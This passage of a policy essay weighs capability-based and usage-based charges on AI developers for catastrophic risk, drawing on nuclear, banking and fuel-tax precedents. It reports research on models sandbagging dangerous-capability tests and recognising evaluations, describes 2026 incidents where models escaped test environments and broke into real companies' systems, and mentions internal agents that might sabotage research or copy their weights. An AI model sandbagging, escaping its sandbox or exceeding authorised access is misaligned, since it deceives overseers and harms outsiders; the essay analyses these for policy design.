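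The index doesn't exist yet. Reti and Weil point to organisations such as METR and the British institute that have built evaluation methods, and suggest that an industry body or standards authority could combine the results. Even a perfect index wouldn't make the coupon equal to expected harm. Investors can lose only what they put in, so they care about the chance of a payout but not about how far the damage exceeds their investment. A $500 million bond would carry the same coupon whether the disaster would do $1 billion or $1 trillion of harm.

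### When a low score saves money

Developers now advertise high scores, but they already have some reason to prefer low scores on dangerous abilities, since high ones can oblige them to add safeguards. A charge based on capability would make that incentive much stronger and extend it to every score level. If scores understate capability by enough, as in the earlier example with invented figures, a capability base can lose its whole advantage over a flat charge.

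A developer could get a low score without cheating, by testing with fewer tokens, running the model at ordinary effort or leaving a formatting problem unfixed. An official would find it hard to prove that any of these was deliberate. The developer of Beam, for instance, would have paid less if it had never noticed the dollar signs.

Sandbagging, whether the developer or the model is responsible, is more worrying because it could also fool a careful outside tester. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), one team prepared five models, some of them secretly sandbagging and the others decoys meant to confuse the auditors. A second team could not reliably tell which were which. According to the paper, current models are unlikely to be able to sandbag on their own initiative without basic monitoring catching them, but people may deliberately train models to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.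 A charge would give them a financial reason to try.

A model can behave differently in a test only if it can tell that it is in one. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models records of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The score was the chance that a model rated a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would give 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family did best. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of models' internal activity that suggest recognition of a test in about 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark and in under 1% of real conversations with Claude.

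The effect on behaviour is less clear. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which changing a model's awareness of being tested altered its safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied by model. In *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it seemed to suspect a test and in 39% of the rest. Yet suspicion didn't appear to change outcomes systematically. One model reasoned that it was probably in a test and that the right answer might be to refuse, but then carried out the hazardous instruction.

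These findings are mostly about how models behave, whereas a capability charge depends on whether they conceal what they can do. The evidence shows that models increasingly have the information they would need to conceal dangerous abilities, and that auditors can't yet be confident of detecting it. It doesn't show that such concealment is widespread among models on sale today.

### What a score misses over time

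A test stops measuring capability once models get nearly everything right. On a benchmark with α = 4 in Ho and colleagues' equation, a model one unit of capability above the benchmark's difficulty scores 98%, and a model two units above scores 99.97%. The second unit is almost two years of progress at the pace Ho and colleagues measured, but it would add less than two percentage points to the base of the charge. Cybench is already close to this point, and Ho and colleagues note that benchmarks often become too easy within months. An authority could keep replacing its tests and use their method to put old and new results on one scale. That requires enough models to take both tests, and estimates for a new test are unreliable while most models still fail it.

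A score also measures a model only as it was on the day of the test. Users can later give it better tools, retrain it or let it work for longer. If running a model becomes ten times cheaper, attackers who could afford 10 million tokens can afford 100 million, and the model becomes more dangerous without any change to it. The authority could retest models every year and bill again for any increase. But once a model's weights are public, its developer can do nothing to reduce the new bill, so the authority would have to set a charge before release that allows for likely improvements.

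Developers also don't get the score until after training, so they have to plan without knowing the charge. They can roughly predict a charge based on general capability, which has risen steadily, but specific dangerous abilities can appear much more suddenly. In February 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed all ten attempts at the 32-step attack, and in April Mythos Preview succeeded in six. A developer planning its training run in 2025 could hardly have budgeted for that jump. Testing partly trained versions would give some warning. It would also be the only way to charge for a dangerous model before thieves could steal the finished version.

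### Making low scores harder to fake

Independent testers are the obvious remedy for lazy testing. They would need a legal right of access, because the developer controls the model. They would need a version without safeguards, to measure what a thief could do with it, and access to models that the company uses only internally. If the authority assigned the testers and paid them from a common fund, developers couldn't choose lenient ones. The testers could also use Li and colleagues' method to find which tests models most easily recognise as tests, and drop those tests.

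The authority could also compare a model's scores on dangerous tasks with the developer's marketing claims and the model's general score. A company that tells its customers that a model is excellent at finding software flaws will struggle to explain a poor score on cyberattacks. The authority should investigate further if a model does much worse on dangerous tasks than its general score predicts, although an honest developer that removed dangerous material from the training data would produce the same pattern.

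Random retesting and penalties would discourage deliberate cheating, but the penalties would have to be large. If understating a score saves $50 million and the authority catches one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Auditors who can't reliably recognise sandbagging will catch fewer cases and will sometimes accuse innocent developers. If a model later proves more capable than its score indicated, it would be fairer to charge the developer the unpaid amount plus interest, and to keep heavy penalties for cases with proof of intent, such as internal messages.

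*The Evaluation Differential* suggests that auditors should report a restricted claim instead of a capability score when models may recognise the test. For example, they might report that a model failed a task under certain conditions while showing signs of recognising the test. The authority needs a number to calculate the charge, however, so it would have to decide how to treat such a result. It could disregard the failure and charge the developer as if its model had the dangerous abilities typical of models with the same general capability score, until the developer provides better evidence.

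Charging by the upper end of the uncertainty interval follows the same principle. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts, which puts the upper end at 56%. At $1 million per percentage point, OpenAI would owe $56 million instead of $20 million. If OpenAI allowed 100 attempts and the model completed 20, the upper end would fall to 29% and OpenAI would owe $29 million. Developers would then gain by giving testers more access. But the interval covers only chance variation between attempts. If a model sandbagged and completed none of the 100, the upper end would be about 4%, and its developer would owe only about $4 million.

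The authority could also use the upper end of the experts' range when it converts scores into losses. In the malware example, it would charge for $1.6 billion of added harm, when the true figure might be $600 million. A charge nearly three times too high would discourage models whose benefits exceed their risks. A Pigouvian tax would instead use the average of the plausible values. More testing by the developer wouldn't reduce this part of the charge, because the experts disagree about what criminals could do with the model, not about how it scored.

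## Deployment volume as the base

Deployment volume reflects how widely a model is used, whereas a capability score is the same whether the model has ten users or a billion. Companies already measure deployment volume because they bill customers for usage.

### Four possible meters

The meters differ in what they count and in who holds the records.

| Meter | What it counts | Who holds the records |
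|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text and other data that a model takes in and produces, including reasoning the customer never sees | Whoever runs the model; a cloud company could keep a second log |
| Active users | Accounts that use the model in a given period | The developer, or the makers of apps built on its model |
| Revenue | Money that customers pay | The developer, its auditors, its bank and its customers |
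| Computing time | Hours that chips spend running models | The cloud company, or the developer if it owns the chips |

These meters can produce very different charges. Suppose one customer asks a model for a recipe every week, using about 50,000 tokens a year, while another uses 100 million tokens trying to break into a company's network. At $10 per million tokens, the first pays 50 cents and the second $1,000. A charge on tokens or revenue is therefore 2,000 times higher for the second customer, while a charge per user is the same for both. Under any of these meters, an accountant who uses 100 million tokens to sort old invoices would incur the same charge as the attacker.

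The European Union can use the number of users as one criterion for singling out a model for stricter duties, but users are hard to count. An account might belong to one person or to a company of 10,000. If people reach a model through another firm's app, the developer may see only the app maker's account.

Revenue is probably the hardest measure of deployment volume to falsify, because a developer that hides sales from the tax authority also has to hide them from its auditors. But a free service may bring in no revenue. If a developer halves its prices and use doubles, its revenue stays the same even though people have twice as many opportunities for misuse.

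Aun, Liew and colleagues (2026) explain in *Token-as-a-Utility* that tokens are a poor unit even for measuring computing. The same sentence has different token counts in different models, and the same content can take up to fifteen times as many tokens in one language as in another. The work needed to produce each token also varies. A chip has to read the model's parameters every time it produces a token, but a single read can serve all the customers using the chip at that moment, so each customer's share of the work depends on how many others there are.

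In a simulation that Aun and colleagues calibrated on real chips, a flat price per token misprices customers by a factor of 7.4. They propose a standard unit, the work of producing one token with a particular small model under fixed conditions. This reduces the error to a factor of 2.4, and a later adjustment for how many customers shared the chips reduces it to 1.06. A risk charge on the developer wouldn't need this precision, since nobody has to divide the developer's total computing time between customers. Such improvements also don't make measured usage a better indicator of danger, because a chip does the same work for a harmless answer as for a dangerous one of the same length.

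Token counts also grow quickly. Aun and colleagues cite official Chinese figures of about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion by March 2026. A charge of $1 per million tokens would have risen from about $100,000 a day to more than $140 million. Expected harm has presumably risen much less than 1,400-fold, so the authority would have had to keep cutting the rate.

### The token tax

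*Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge on model use, which governments would collect at the point of sale. Under a 10% tax, a developer that bills a customer $1 pays the government 10 cents. The tax is therefore closer to a tax on revenue than on tokens, although the rate would vary by model family and language.

The cloud company that runs the model would check the developer's figures in up to three stages:

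1. It compares the token counts that the developer reports with its own logs, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, the developer pays a "norm" amount based on average use of that type of model, an idea that Irwin and colleagues take from Norway.
3. If no reliable norm exists, outside auditors inspect how the model generates its output.

Irwin and colleagues admit that the first two stages are unsolved, so for now every audit would need the third stage. Companies are likely to resist it because it exposes their secrets. Logs alone aren't enough because a developer can divide the same text into tokens in several valid ways, secretly substitute a cheaper model, or generate reasoning the auditor can't see.

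A developer has an incentive to report fewer tokens to the tax authority but more to customers who pay by the token. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that a provider can profitably report that its output was split into more tokens than the model generated. An authority could require the same count on the invoice and the tax return, so that a developer could reduce its tax only by reducing its revenue.

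Each country would tax the tokens billed to users within it. A developer couldn't avoid Greek tax by running its model outside Greece, and Greece would receive revenue even without a leading AI company. This suits the tax's purpose of replacing the revenue that governments lose when AI displaces workers and limiting inequality between countries. Irwin and colleagues didn't design it to price catastrophic risk, and a government would have to change several features to use it that way.

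The tax that Irwin and colleagues propose covers only final consumption, so a chatbot that one business sells to another is exempt. This is sensible for raising revenue, because it avoids taxing companies' inputs. But it would tax an AI agent that helps children with homework and exempt one with access to a thousand companies' networks, which could do far more harm. They would also exempt AI companies with low revenue, however dangerous their models are.

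The norm amounts would hide the heaviest use. If the authority couldn't verify a count, it would charge the developer as much for an attack that took 100 million tokens as for an average run.

Governments would also have to agree on a rate that reflected harm to everyone. Misuse by a customer in Greece could kill people anywhere, but Greece has only about 0.1% of the world's population. If Greece set its rate to cover only the expected harm to its own residents, the charge would be roughly a thousandth of what it should be.

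One argument for the token tax does carry over to a risk charge. If a developer learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the operations, a tax on operations falls by half, while a tax on tokens doesn't change. Irwin and colleagues care about this because the tokens still displace the same amount of paid work. It matters for a risk charge because the tokens are also just as useful to an attacker. But the charge has to be a fixed amount per token, because a charge set as a percentage of the price would fall whenever competition forced developers to pass their savings on to customers.

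### Which dangers grow with use

Misuse is the danger that most clearly grows with use. If each of N users independently has a probability p of committing a disastrous misuse in a given year, the chance of at least one is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p is one in ten billion. With 100 million users the chance is 1.0% a year, and with a billion it is 9.5%. The chance grows almost in proportion to the number of users while it is small, then levels off as it approaches 100%. The expected number of disasters, N × p, doesn't level off. If each disaster does $1 trillion of harm, every extra user adds $100 of expected harm a year, and a charge of $100 per user is right however many users there are. (Human extinction can happen only once, so for that the first formula is the relevant one.)

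Real users differ. The chance would also be 1.0% if only 1,000 of the 100 million users wanted to cause a disaster and each had a one-in-100,000 chance of succeeding. Adding another 100 million users who didn't want to cause one would then double the charge without adding to the risk. People who want help with a weapon may also be among the first to sign up, so most of the risk would come early. Nor are users' chances independent, since one person who finds a way around a model's safeguards can tell everybody else.

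Other dangers can arise even if a model has no customers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) describes how an AI agent inside the company that built it might sabotage research, copy its own weights to outside computers, or win human supporters through persuasion or coercion. Some of this could happen during training. Apollo Research (2025), which studies the risks of advanced AI, calls the governance of internal deployment a blind spot.

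The risk from internal agents grows with their use. A company that runs a million of them gives them more chances to do damage than one that runs ten. But sales don't measure internal use, and a developer with no customers may use its model heavily.

The risk of model theft depends mainly on security. Serving more customers may increase it a little by putting copies of a model in more data centres, but thieves can also target a model that nobody sells. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a Substack essay, mentions a reported breach in April 2026, when an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. If the report is right, outsiders reached a model with hardly any customers, though using a model without permission is much less serious than stealing its weights.

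### Harm during testing in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the answers to the test. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had deliberately reduced their safeguards. It sells one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, but *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI 2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model. OpenAI used that model only internally, so a charge on sales would have been zero for it.

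Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six in which Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 got into a database holding several hundred rows of a company's data. An internal research model broke into another company's application and stopped when it concluded the target was real.

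Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January. The British government's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

Several of these models were or became commercial products, so their developers would have owed a deployment charge on them. But the charge wouldn't have depended on the testing, so neither company would have owed less if it had sealed its test environments properly. The incidents also raise a problem for a capability charge, because such a charge would require more tests of this kind, including tests without safeguards.

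The damage was far short of a catastrophe. The incidents also aren't evidence that unreleased models are generally more dangerous than released ones, because the testers had instructed the models to carry out attacks and had removed protections that customers' versions have. Anthropic at first regarded its incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their targets were real and had acted recklessly.

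Anthropic, which is judging its own models, still considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious. METR has agreed to investigate independently. Whatever METR concludes, the models harmed outsiders while nobody was paying to use them.

### Use that a charge on sales would miss

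The obvious way to cover internal deployment is to count internal tokens as well. Anthropic's search suggests that a large developer has the records to do this. A charge based on revenue wouldn't work, since a company doesn't normally bill itself, but a fixed charge per token would.

The harder problem is deciding which internal use to charge for. Charging for all internal use would make safety testing more expensive. Exempting testing would exclude the activity that went wrong in July and give developers a reason to describe other work as testing. An internal token may also carry a very different risk from a customer's token, particularly if the model is working on the company's own security or training its successor.

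Faivre and Cen warn that a tax covering only models accessed through a developer's service could encourage companies to develop their own. They consider taxing purchases of data-centre computing instead, which would cover both training and running models. Large firms could avoid that tax by building their own data centres, unless it also covered a firm's use of its own chips. The tax would then have to be a fixed amount per unit of computing, because there would be no sale price to tax.

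Customers can also download a model and run it themselves. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's security team did this when it used its own open-source models to reconstruct the July break-in. No developer billed Hugging Face for those tokens. Attackers can run models in the same way, and Irwin and colleagues regard self-hosting as a core problem for their tax. They suggest research on an international register of advanced chips and on hardware that can show how its owner is using it.

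Deployment is hardest to measure when a developer publishes its model's weights, because the developer then can't reliably tell how much people use the model. Counting downloads wouldn't help much, since one download might serve millions of people or sit unused, and anyone who has a copy can pass it on. A deployment charge would therefore favour the riskier form of release, because a developer that keeps control of its model, watches for misuse and can withdraw access would pay for every token, while one that gives the weights away would pay nothing. This gap could soon matter for serious risks, since OpenAI expects many models outside the company, including open-source ones, to reach capabilities comparable to those in the Hugging Face incident.

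A token charge can cover services from abroad more easily. Faivre and Cen note that governments outside the United States already tax digital services as final consumption and collect the money from the seller at checkout. A token charge could work the same way wherever the developer trained or ran the model. A multinational company might still buy its tokens through a subsidiary in a country without the charge. Irwin and colleagues also expect political resistance, because the United States threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. They think countries acting together would be harder to intimidate than a single one.

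Finally, a developer can change how its models divide text into tokens. When Anthropic released Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it warned that the same input could produce up to 1.35 times as many tokens. The programmer Simon Willison highlights an increase of about 30% from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to Sonnet 5, which he calls effectively a 30% price increase because the standard price per token did not change. Under a fixed charge per token, Anthropic would have owed about 30% more for the same text.

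Developers would therefore have a reason to divide text into fewer, longer pieces instead. Irwin and colleagues don't mind this, because they expect it to save energy, but it would reduce a risk charge without reducing risk. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* proposes billing customers by the character, and an authority could adopt the same unit. The charge would then no longer depend on how a developer divides text. The authority would still have to count hidden reasoning, and it would need another unit for images. Expressing the same thing also takes more characters in some languages than in others.

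### Charging near the customer or near the developer

Faivre and Cen would charge near the customer when harm grows with use, demand responds to price, and customers can switch to something less harmful. They give data centres' demand for electricity as an example of harm that grows with use. They would charge near production when harm is hard to reverse, as with the unrestricted availability of frontier models without safeguards.

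On this reasoning, a charge on the developer's own activity should cover the risks of theft, testing accidents and loss of control inside a company. Some everyday harms that grow with use, such as the spread of misinformation, are better suited to a charge on sales.

Biological misuse doesn't fit neatly into either category. It becomes more likely as the number of users grows, but a pandemic is irreversible, and a higher token price won't deter anyone who wants to start one or steer them to a less harmful alternative. A charge near the customer can therefore reduce the risk only by changing what the developer does, above all whether it offers the dangerous ability to the public. The developer decides this before the first sale. The prospect of years of token charges might influence the decision, but so would a single charge at release, which could also apply to models with published weights.

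### The burden on useful work

Critics of compute and token taxes object that they make all useful work with AI more expensive. Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026) relies on a result by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that governments should not tax goods that businesses use to produce other goods. A compute tax would raise companies' costs for discovering drugs, forecasting the weather and detecting fraud. The newsletter adds that any definition of taxable computing would be either easy to avoid or absurdly broad.

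Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* similarly objects to treating computing as a vice, like smoking. Both pieces cite the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, who compare such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

These critics mainly address proposals to slow automation or replace lost wage taxes. Their argument is weaker against a risk charge, because the Diamond–Mirrlees result doesn't rule out a tax that corrects harm to others. If every steel mill had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of destroying the nearest city, taxing steel would be reasonable.

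Economic Forces accepts the Pigouvian principle but points out that computing may also benefit outsiders, which would be a reason to subsidize it. For example, chip makers' experience may make later chips cheaper. A government could pay for such benefits separately, through research grants, and still charge for the risk. The newsletter also questions externality arguments in general, because people can assert whatever benefit or harm suits them. That objection is harder to answer while estimates of catastrophic risk remain so uncertain.

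Economic Forces objects less to a tax on final sales, but such a tax would bring back the exemption for business use, which is poorly suited to a risk charge.

The criticism is strongest against deployment as the base, because nearly all use is harmless. Suppose a developer sells $10 billion of tokens a year and its model causes $1 billion of expected harm, all of it from 500 customers who would pay almost any price. A 10% charge raises the right total. If the developer passes the charge on in full and the harmless customers buy 10% less, they lose about $50 million a year of value on top of the charge they pay. At 20%, with twice the reduction in use, they would lose about $200 million.

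The 500 dangerous customers carry on as before. If each spends $1,000 a year, refusing to serve them would remove the whole $1 billion of expected harm and reduce the developer's charge by $50,000.

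## What charges on other hazards show about the choice of base

Governments have long charged for hazards they can't measure directly. The United States has charged nuclear operators by reactor capacity, a measure of size much like training compute. Banks pay for deposit insurance at rates that depend on a risk score, and a capability charge would work in much the same way. A fuel tax depends on use, like a charge per token.

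### The nuclear indemnity fee

Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, reactor operators had to buy as much private liability insurance as they could get, which was then $60 million. The government promised to cover up to $500 million of damage beyond that. In return, each operator paid an annual fee:

fee = $30 × thermal capacity in megawatts

The operator of a 3,000-megawatt reactor owed $90,000 a year, so the government would break even only if it paid out the full $500 million no more than once in about 5,600 years of a reactor's operation.

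The fee hardly matters today. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, explains that the government's indemnity shrank as private cover grew. In 1977 the Commission introduced lower rates for smaller indemnities, down to $6 per megawatt. Large operating reactors now have so much other cover that the government no longer indemnifies them, but their operators still owe a minimum fee of $100 a year, which costs the Commission about $45 to collect. The online edition of federal regulations (eCFR) still listed the 1977 rates in August 2026.

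Trout complains that a fee based on reactor size rewards no precaution except building a smaller reactor. Such a fee also tracks risk poorly among reactors of similar size. Arceneaux and colleagues list the costliest accident projected in operators' own risk studies for several plants. At Indian Point 2, near New York City, that accident would cause $42.2 billion of damage outside the plant and happen about once in 1.5 million years. At Nine Mile Point 2, in a rural area, it would cause $10.9 billion of damage but happen about once in 147,000 years. The expected loss from that accident is therefore about $27,000 a year at Indian Point 2 and $74,000 at Nine Mile Point 2.

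At $30 per megawatt, the fees would be $96,000 and $104,000. One reactor has almost three times the expected loss of the other, but its fee would be only 8% higher. A fee based on the number of people living nearby would have done worse, because it would have charged more for Indian Point. (The figures cover only one kind of accident at each plant, and Arceneaux and colleagues warn that such estimates are uncertain.)

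Capacity is still a good way to tell a power station from a university's research reactor. Training compute is probably also a good filter but a poor base for the charge. Trout argues that even such crude measures can restrain how much firms do, which would help if competition is making AI developers release products too fast. The nuclear fee was too small to test that argument, since $90,000 a year is trivial next to the cost of a reactor.

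The unchanged rates also point to a risk in charging by compute. A megawatt of heat means the same now as it did in 1977, so inflation is the main problem with an old rate. If the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, a rate per operation would be badly out of date before the legislature next reviewed it.

### An equal share for every reactor

In 1975 Congress replaced most of the government's promise with one from the industry. If an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, the operators of all large reactors split the excess equally:

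payment per reactor = (damage − the plant's own insurance) / number of reactors

US nuclear reactor operators pay a retrospective premium, a charge due only after an accident. Congress capped it at $5 million per reactor in 1975 and raised the cap to $63 million in 1988. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) puts the current cap at $158.0 million, or $165.9 million with a surcharge. Premiums from 95 reactors, plus the plant's own $500 million of insurance, provide up to $16.3 billion for each accident. Operators pay at most $24.7 million per reactor in a year, so paying the full premium would take almost seven years.

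The base is the number of reactors. After a $5 billion accident, each reactor's owner would owe about $47 million, and the owner of the reactor that failed would owe no more than the rest. A company with one reactor would therefore save only about 1% of the shared cost by preventing such an accident. The charge doesn't depend on how dangerous each reactor is, either. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the 95 reactors in the scheme include San Onofre Unit 1, which no longer operates. Its owner would presumably owe the same as the owner of a reactor running at full power.

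Nuclear operators owe nothing more once damage passes the $16.3 billion limit. Arceneaux and colleagues concede that operators have little financial reason to work harder to prevent an enormous release than a smaller one, since they may owe the same for either. Damage from an accident could exceed the limit. For the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, the Congressional Research Service cites media reports of more than $90 billion in damages to the public, while Arceneaux and colleagues give $200 billion.

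The industry has accepted the arrangement, partly because liability is limited. A representative of the nuclear insurers told a Senate hearing in 2002 that very few utilities would agree to pay for an accident on the other side of the country if their liability had no limit. The Commission also checked that utilities could afford the payments. In a 1976 study of four utilities, the finance professor Ronald Melicher concluded that each could pay $5 million without undue stress. No operator has ever had to pay under the arrangement, because no American accident has done more damage than the plant's own insurance covered. The largest, at Three Mile Island in 1979, led to payments of about $71 million.

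Sharing the cost gives operators a reason to watch one another. In an earlier paper on nuclear insurance, Trout describes how the industry's safety body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, inspects plants and spreads good practice. It once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer dismissed by passing on warnings they had ignored. But Trout attributes this self-regulation to peer pressure, fragile public trust and the threat of government action. The retrospective premium may also have contributed, though its effect is hard to separate from the others.

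#### The hundred-megawatt threshold

Only reactors with an electrical capacity of at least 100 megawatts owe the retrospective premium. NuScale has designed a plant with up to six reactors of 77 megawatts each, or 462 megawatts in total. The plant's owner would owe no retrospective premium. The owner would need at most $74 million of insurance, and the government would cover further damage up to a total of $560 million. The owner of a single 462-megawatt reactor would have to buy $500 million of insurance and could owe another $165.9 million after an accident anywhere in the country.

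An AI developer could use a similar gap by keeping each training run just below a compute threshold, though the Congressional Research Service doesn't suggest that NuScale chose 77 megawatts to avoid the premium.

Congress has dealt with a related problem for slightly larger reactors. If a plant combines several reactors of 100 to 300 megawatts each, with a total of no more than 1,300 megawatts, the law treats them as one. Six reactors of 120 megawatts could then owe $165.9 million in total instead of $995.6 million. The rule stops the charge from penalising a design for dividing the same capacity into more units. A charge per AI model would need a similar rule, or it would favour one large model that does everything over several small ones that do less.

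### How insurers rate individual plants

Private insurers price each plant separately, which the government's formulas never did. American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of 23 companies in 2019, considers a reactor's type, use, size, location, containment and operating record. Size and location usually affect the premium most. The pool then adds a credit or a surcharge for how well the reactor has performed compared with the others it insures. According to the pool's *Engineering for Safety*, its engineers also inspect plants to collect information for rating them and to recommend ways to reduce losses.

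In 2019 the average premium for $450 million of cover was $987,000 at a site with one reactor and $1.5 million at a site with two. Arceneaux and colleagues explain that insurers hold about 75% of each premium in reserve for ten years and then return what the industry's claims haven't used up. Insurers returned 92% of the reserve from 2008 premiums but only 21% from 1989 premiums. For a plant paying $987,000, a refund at the 2008 rate would reduce the final cost to about $300,000, and one at the 1989 rate would reduce it only to about $830,000.

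The size of the refund depends on the whole industry's claims, so a careful operator gets no more back than a careless one and is rewarded for its care only through the initial rating.

Trout, who now works for a company that insures AI, finds the ratings encouraging. The surcharge that follows inspections correlates with the Commission's reports on each plant and with a safety index that the industry's own inspectors normally keep private. The insurers also seem to have been right about the general level of danger. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected serious damage to a reactor core about once in 400 reactor-years. The latest official estimate had been once in 20,000, but a 1992 review of actual events showed that the insurers had been closer.

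The 1992 review supports the insurers' view of the average reactor's risk, but it doesn't show that they can tell a safe plant from a dangerous one. The correlation suggests that three groups of inspectors agree about which plants are well run, but all three could overlook the same fault. There have been too few serious accidents to check the ratings of individual plants against results.

A capability charge would face the same difficulty with worse evidence, because a capability test leaves out the developer's safeguards, whereas a nuclear inspector can examine valves, staff training and containment. The nuclear record supports rating a developer's precautions more than it supports charging by test scores. It also suggests that insurers gain confidence slowly. Members of the pool kept 31% of the risk in 1998 and passed the rest to other insurers, but by 2019 they kept 66%. Even so, the most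 they will cover at one site has fallen from $546 million in 1957, in 2019 dollars, to $450 million.

### Deposit insurance

The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) repays American depositors when a bank fails and charges banks for this protection. For almost sixty years it charged every bank the same rate per dollar of deposits. A bank that made reckless loans paid as much as a cautious bank with the same deposits, which is the problem with every flat charge on activity.

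In 1993 the FDIC began to vary a bank's insurance rate according to its capital and examiners' ratings. But from 1996 to 2006 more than nine in ten banks paid nothing, because the law largely barred the FDIC from charging well-rated banks once its fund had reached a target size. Those banks could still fail, and they could take in new insured deposits without paying for them. A government that charged AI developers only until a disaster fund was full would make the same mistake, because a full fund doesn't make the next model any safer.

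The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 changed the base. Since April 2011 the formula has been

charge = rate × (average total assets − average tangible equity)

Tangible equity is roughly the owners' own money in the bank, so the base is close to everything the bank owes. Suppose two banks each have $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of equity. One has $50 billion of deposits, the other has $85 billion, and both borrow the rest in financial markets. At 10 cents per $100, the old base of deposits would produce bills of $50 million and $85 million, while the new base would produce a bill of $90 million for each bank. (In practice, the FDIC lowered its rates because the base had grown.) A bank can no longer cut its bill by replacing deposits with market borrowing, which does not make failure less likely. Larger banks also have to report daily averages, so shrinking for a day at the end of the quarter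 saves them very little.

The base still measures size. A bank that sells government bonds and buys risky loans has the same total assets as before, so only the rate can reflect the change. Under the 2011 schedule, rates ran from 2.5 to 45 cents per $100 after adjustments, an 18-fold range. For large banks, the FDIC calculated the rate from examiners' confidential ratings and financial measures such as capital and loan quality. Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal for AI developers borrows from this model.

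Kreicher, McCauley and McGuire (2013), in *The 2011 FDIC Assessment on Banks' Managed Liabilities*, studied how banks responded to the new base. At the time, a bank could borrow cheaply overnight, leave the money at the Federal Reserve and earn 0.25% interest. The charge now applied to that borrowing, which made the trade less profitable for American banks. Some of the activity moved to American branches of foreign banks, which mostly had no FDIC insurance and didn't pay the charge, and these branches came to hold more of the reserves.

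That trade was fairly harmless, but if a charge on AI developers had the same effect, the work might move to companies the authority can't inspect.

For a capability charge, the most useful feature of the FDIC's approach is that it takes the base from audited accounts and confines contestable judgements to the rate, where an error can multiply a bill by no more than 18. A charge directly proportional to expected harm, as estimated from a capability score, would have no such limit. However, if one model is a thousand times more dangerous than another of the same size, an 18-fold range of rates can't reflect the difference.

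### Motor fuel

A fuel tax is the most familiar charge on use. It works well for carbon dioxide, but emissions of the pollutants that damage the lungs of people near roads depend on the car as well as the fuel. An old car with a failing catalytic converter can emit many times as much of these pollutants per gallon as a new one.

Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, used data from California's compulsory emissions tests, which record a car's exhaust emissions and mileage. They found that even the best uniform fuel tax would remove less than a third of the welfare loss from local air pollution. Their baseline is no tax, whereas the baseline for the R-squared result of Jacobsen and colleagues is a flat tax set at the average harm.

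An invented example shows why the share is so low. Nine clean cars each do 10 cents of harm per gallon, and one dirty car does $1. If all ten drivers respond equally to price, the best uniform tax is the average harm, 19 cents. The clean cars' owners then pay nearly twice what they should, and the dirty car's owner pays less than a fifth of what they should. Because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the tax and the harm, the uniform tax removes only 33% of the loss that would occur with no tax.

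Knittel and Sandler found that owners of dirtier cars cut their driving more when fuel prices rise, so the best uniform tax is higher than the simple average of the cars' harms. It should weight each car's harm by how much its driver responds. If the dirty car's driver responds three times as strongly as each of the others, the best tax in the example rises from 19 to 32.5 cents and removes 41% of the loss.

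The same rule weakens the case for a charge on AI tokens, because the most dangerous customers probably respond least to price. If they don't respond at all, the harm they do has no effect on the best tax rate. In the example, the best tax would fall to 10 cents, the harm done by the clean cars. The harm done by ordinary AI customers is close to zero, so a token charge would have to reduce risk by changing whom the developer chooses to serve.

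Removing the dirty car would work better than any fuel tax alone. The nine remaining cars would all do the same harm per gallon, so a tax of 10 cents a gallon would match that harm exactly. California's emissions tests serve a similar purpose, because a car that fails normally needs repairs before its owner can register it again. The equivalent for an AI developer is refusing to serve dangerous customers, but a charge per token gives the developer little incentive to do so.

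### Where the comparison fails

There is plenty of evidence about the harm that banks and cars cause. Hundreds of American banks have failed since 2008, so the FDIC can check whether its scores would have predicted the failures. California tests millions of cars. Frontier AI has had incidents, such as the break-ins during testing in 2026, but no catastrophe that could be used to check a score.

The nuclear industry is closer to AI in this respect. Arceneaux and colleagues report that its insurers have no significant loss history and rely mainly on judgement. But engineers can trace how a pump failure might lead to a damaged core and then to a release, and a reactor changes little from one year to the next. Nobody has a comparable account of how a language model might cause a disaster, and a developer may replace the model before an inspector has finished the report.

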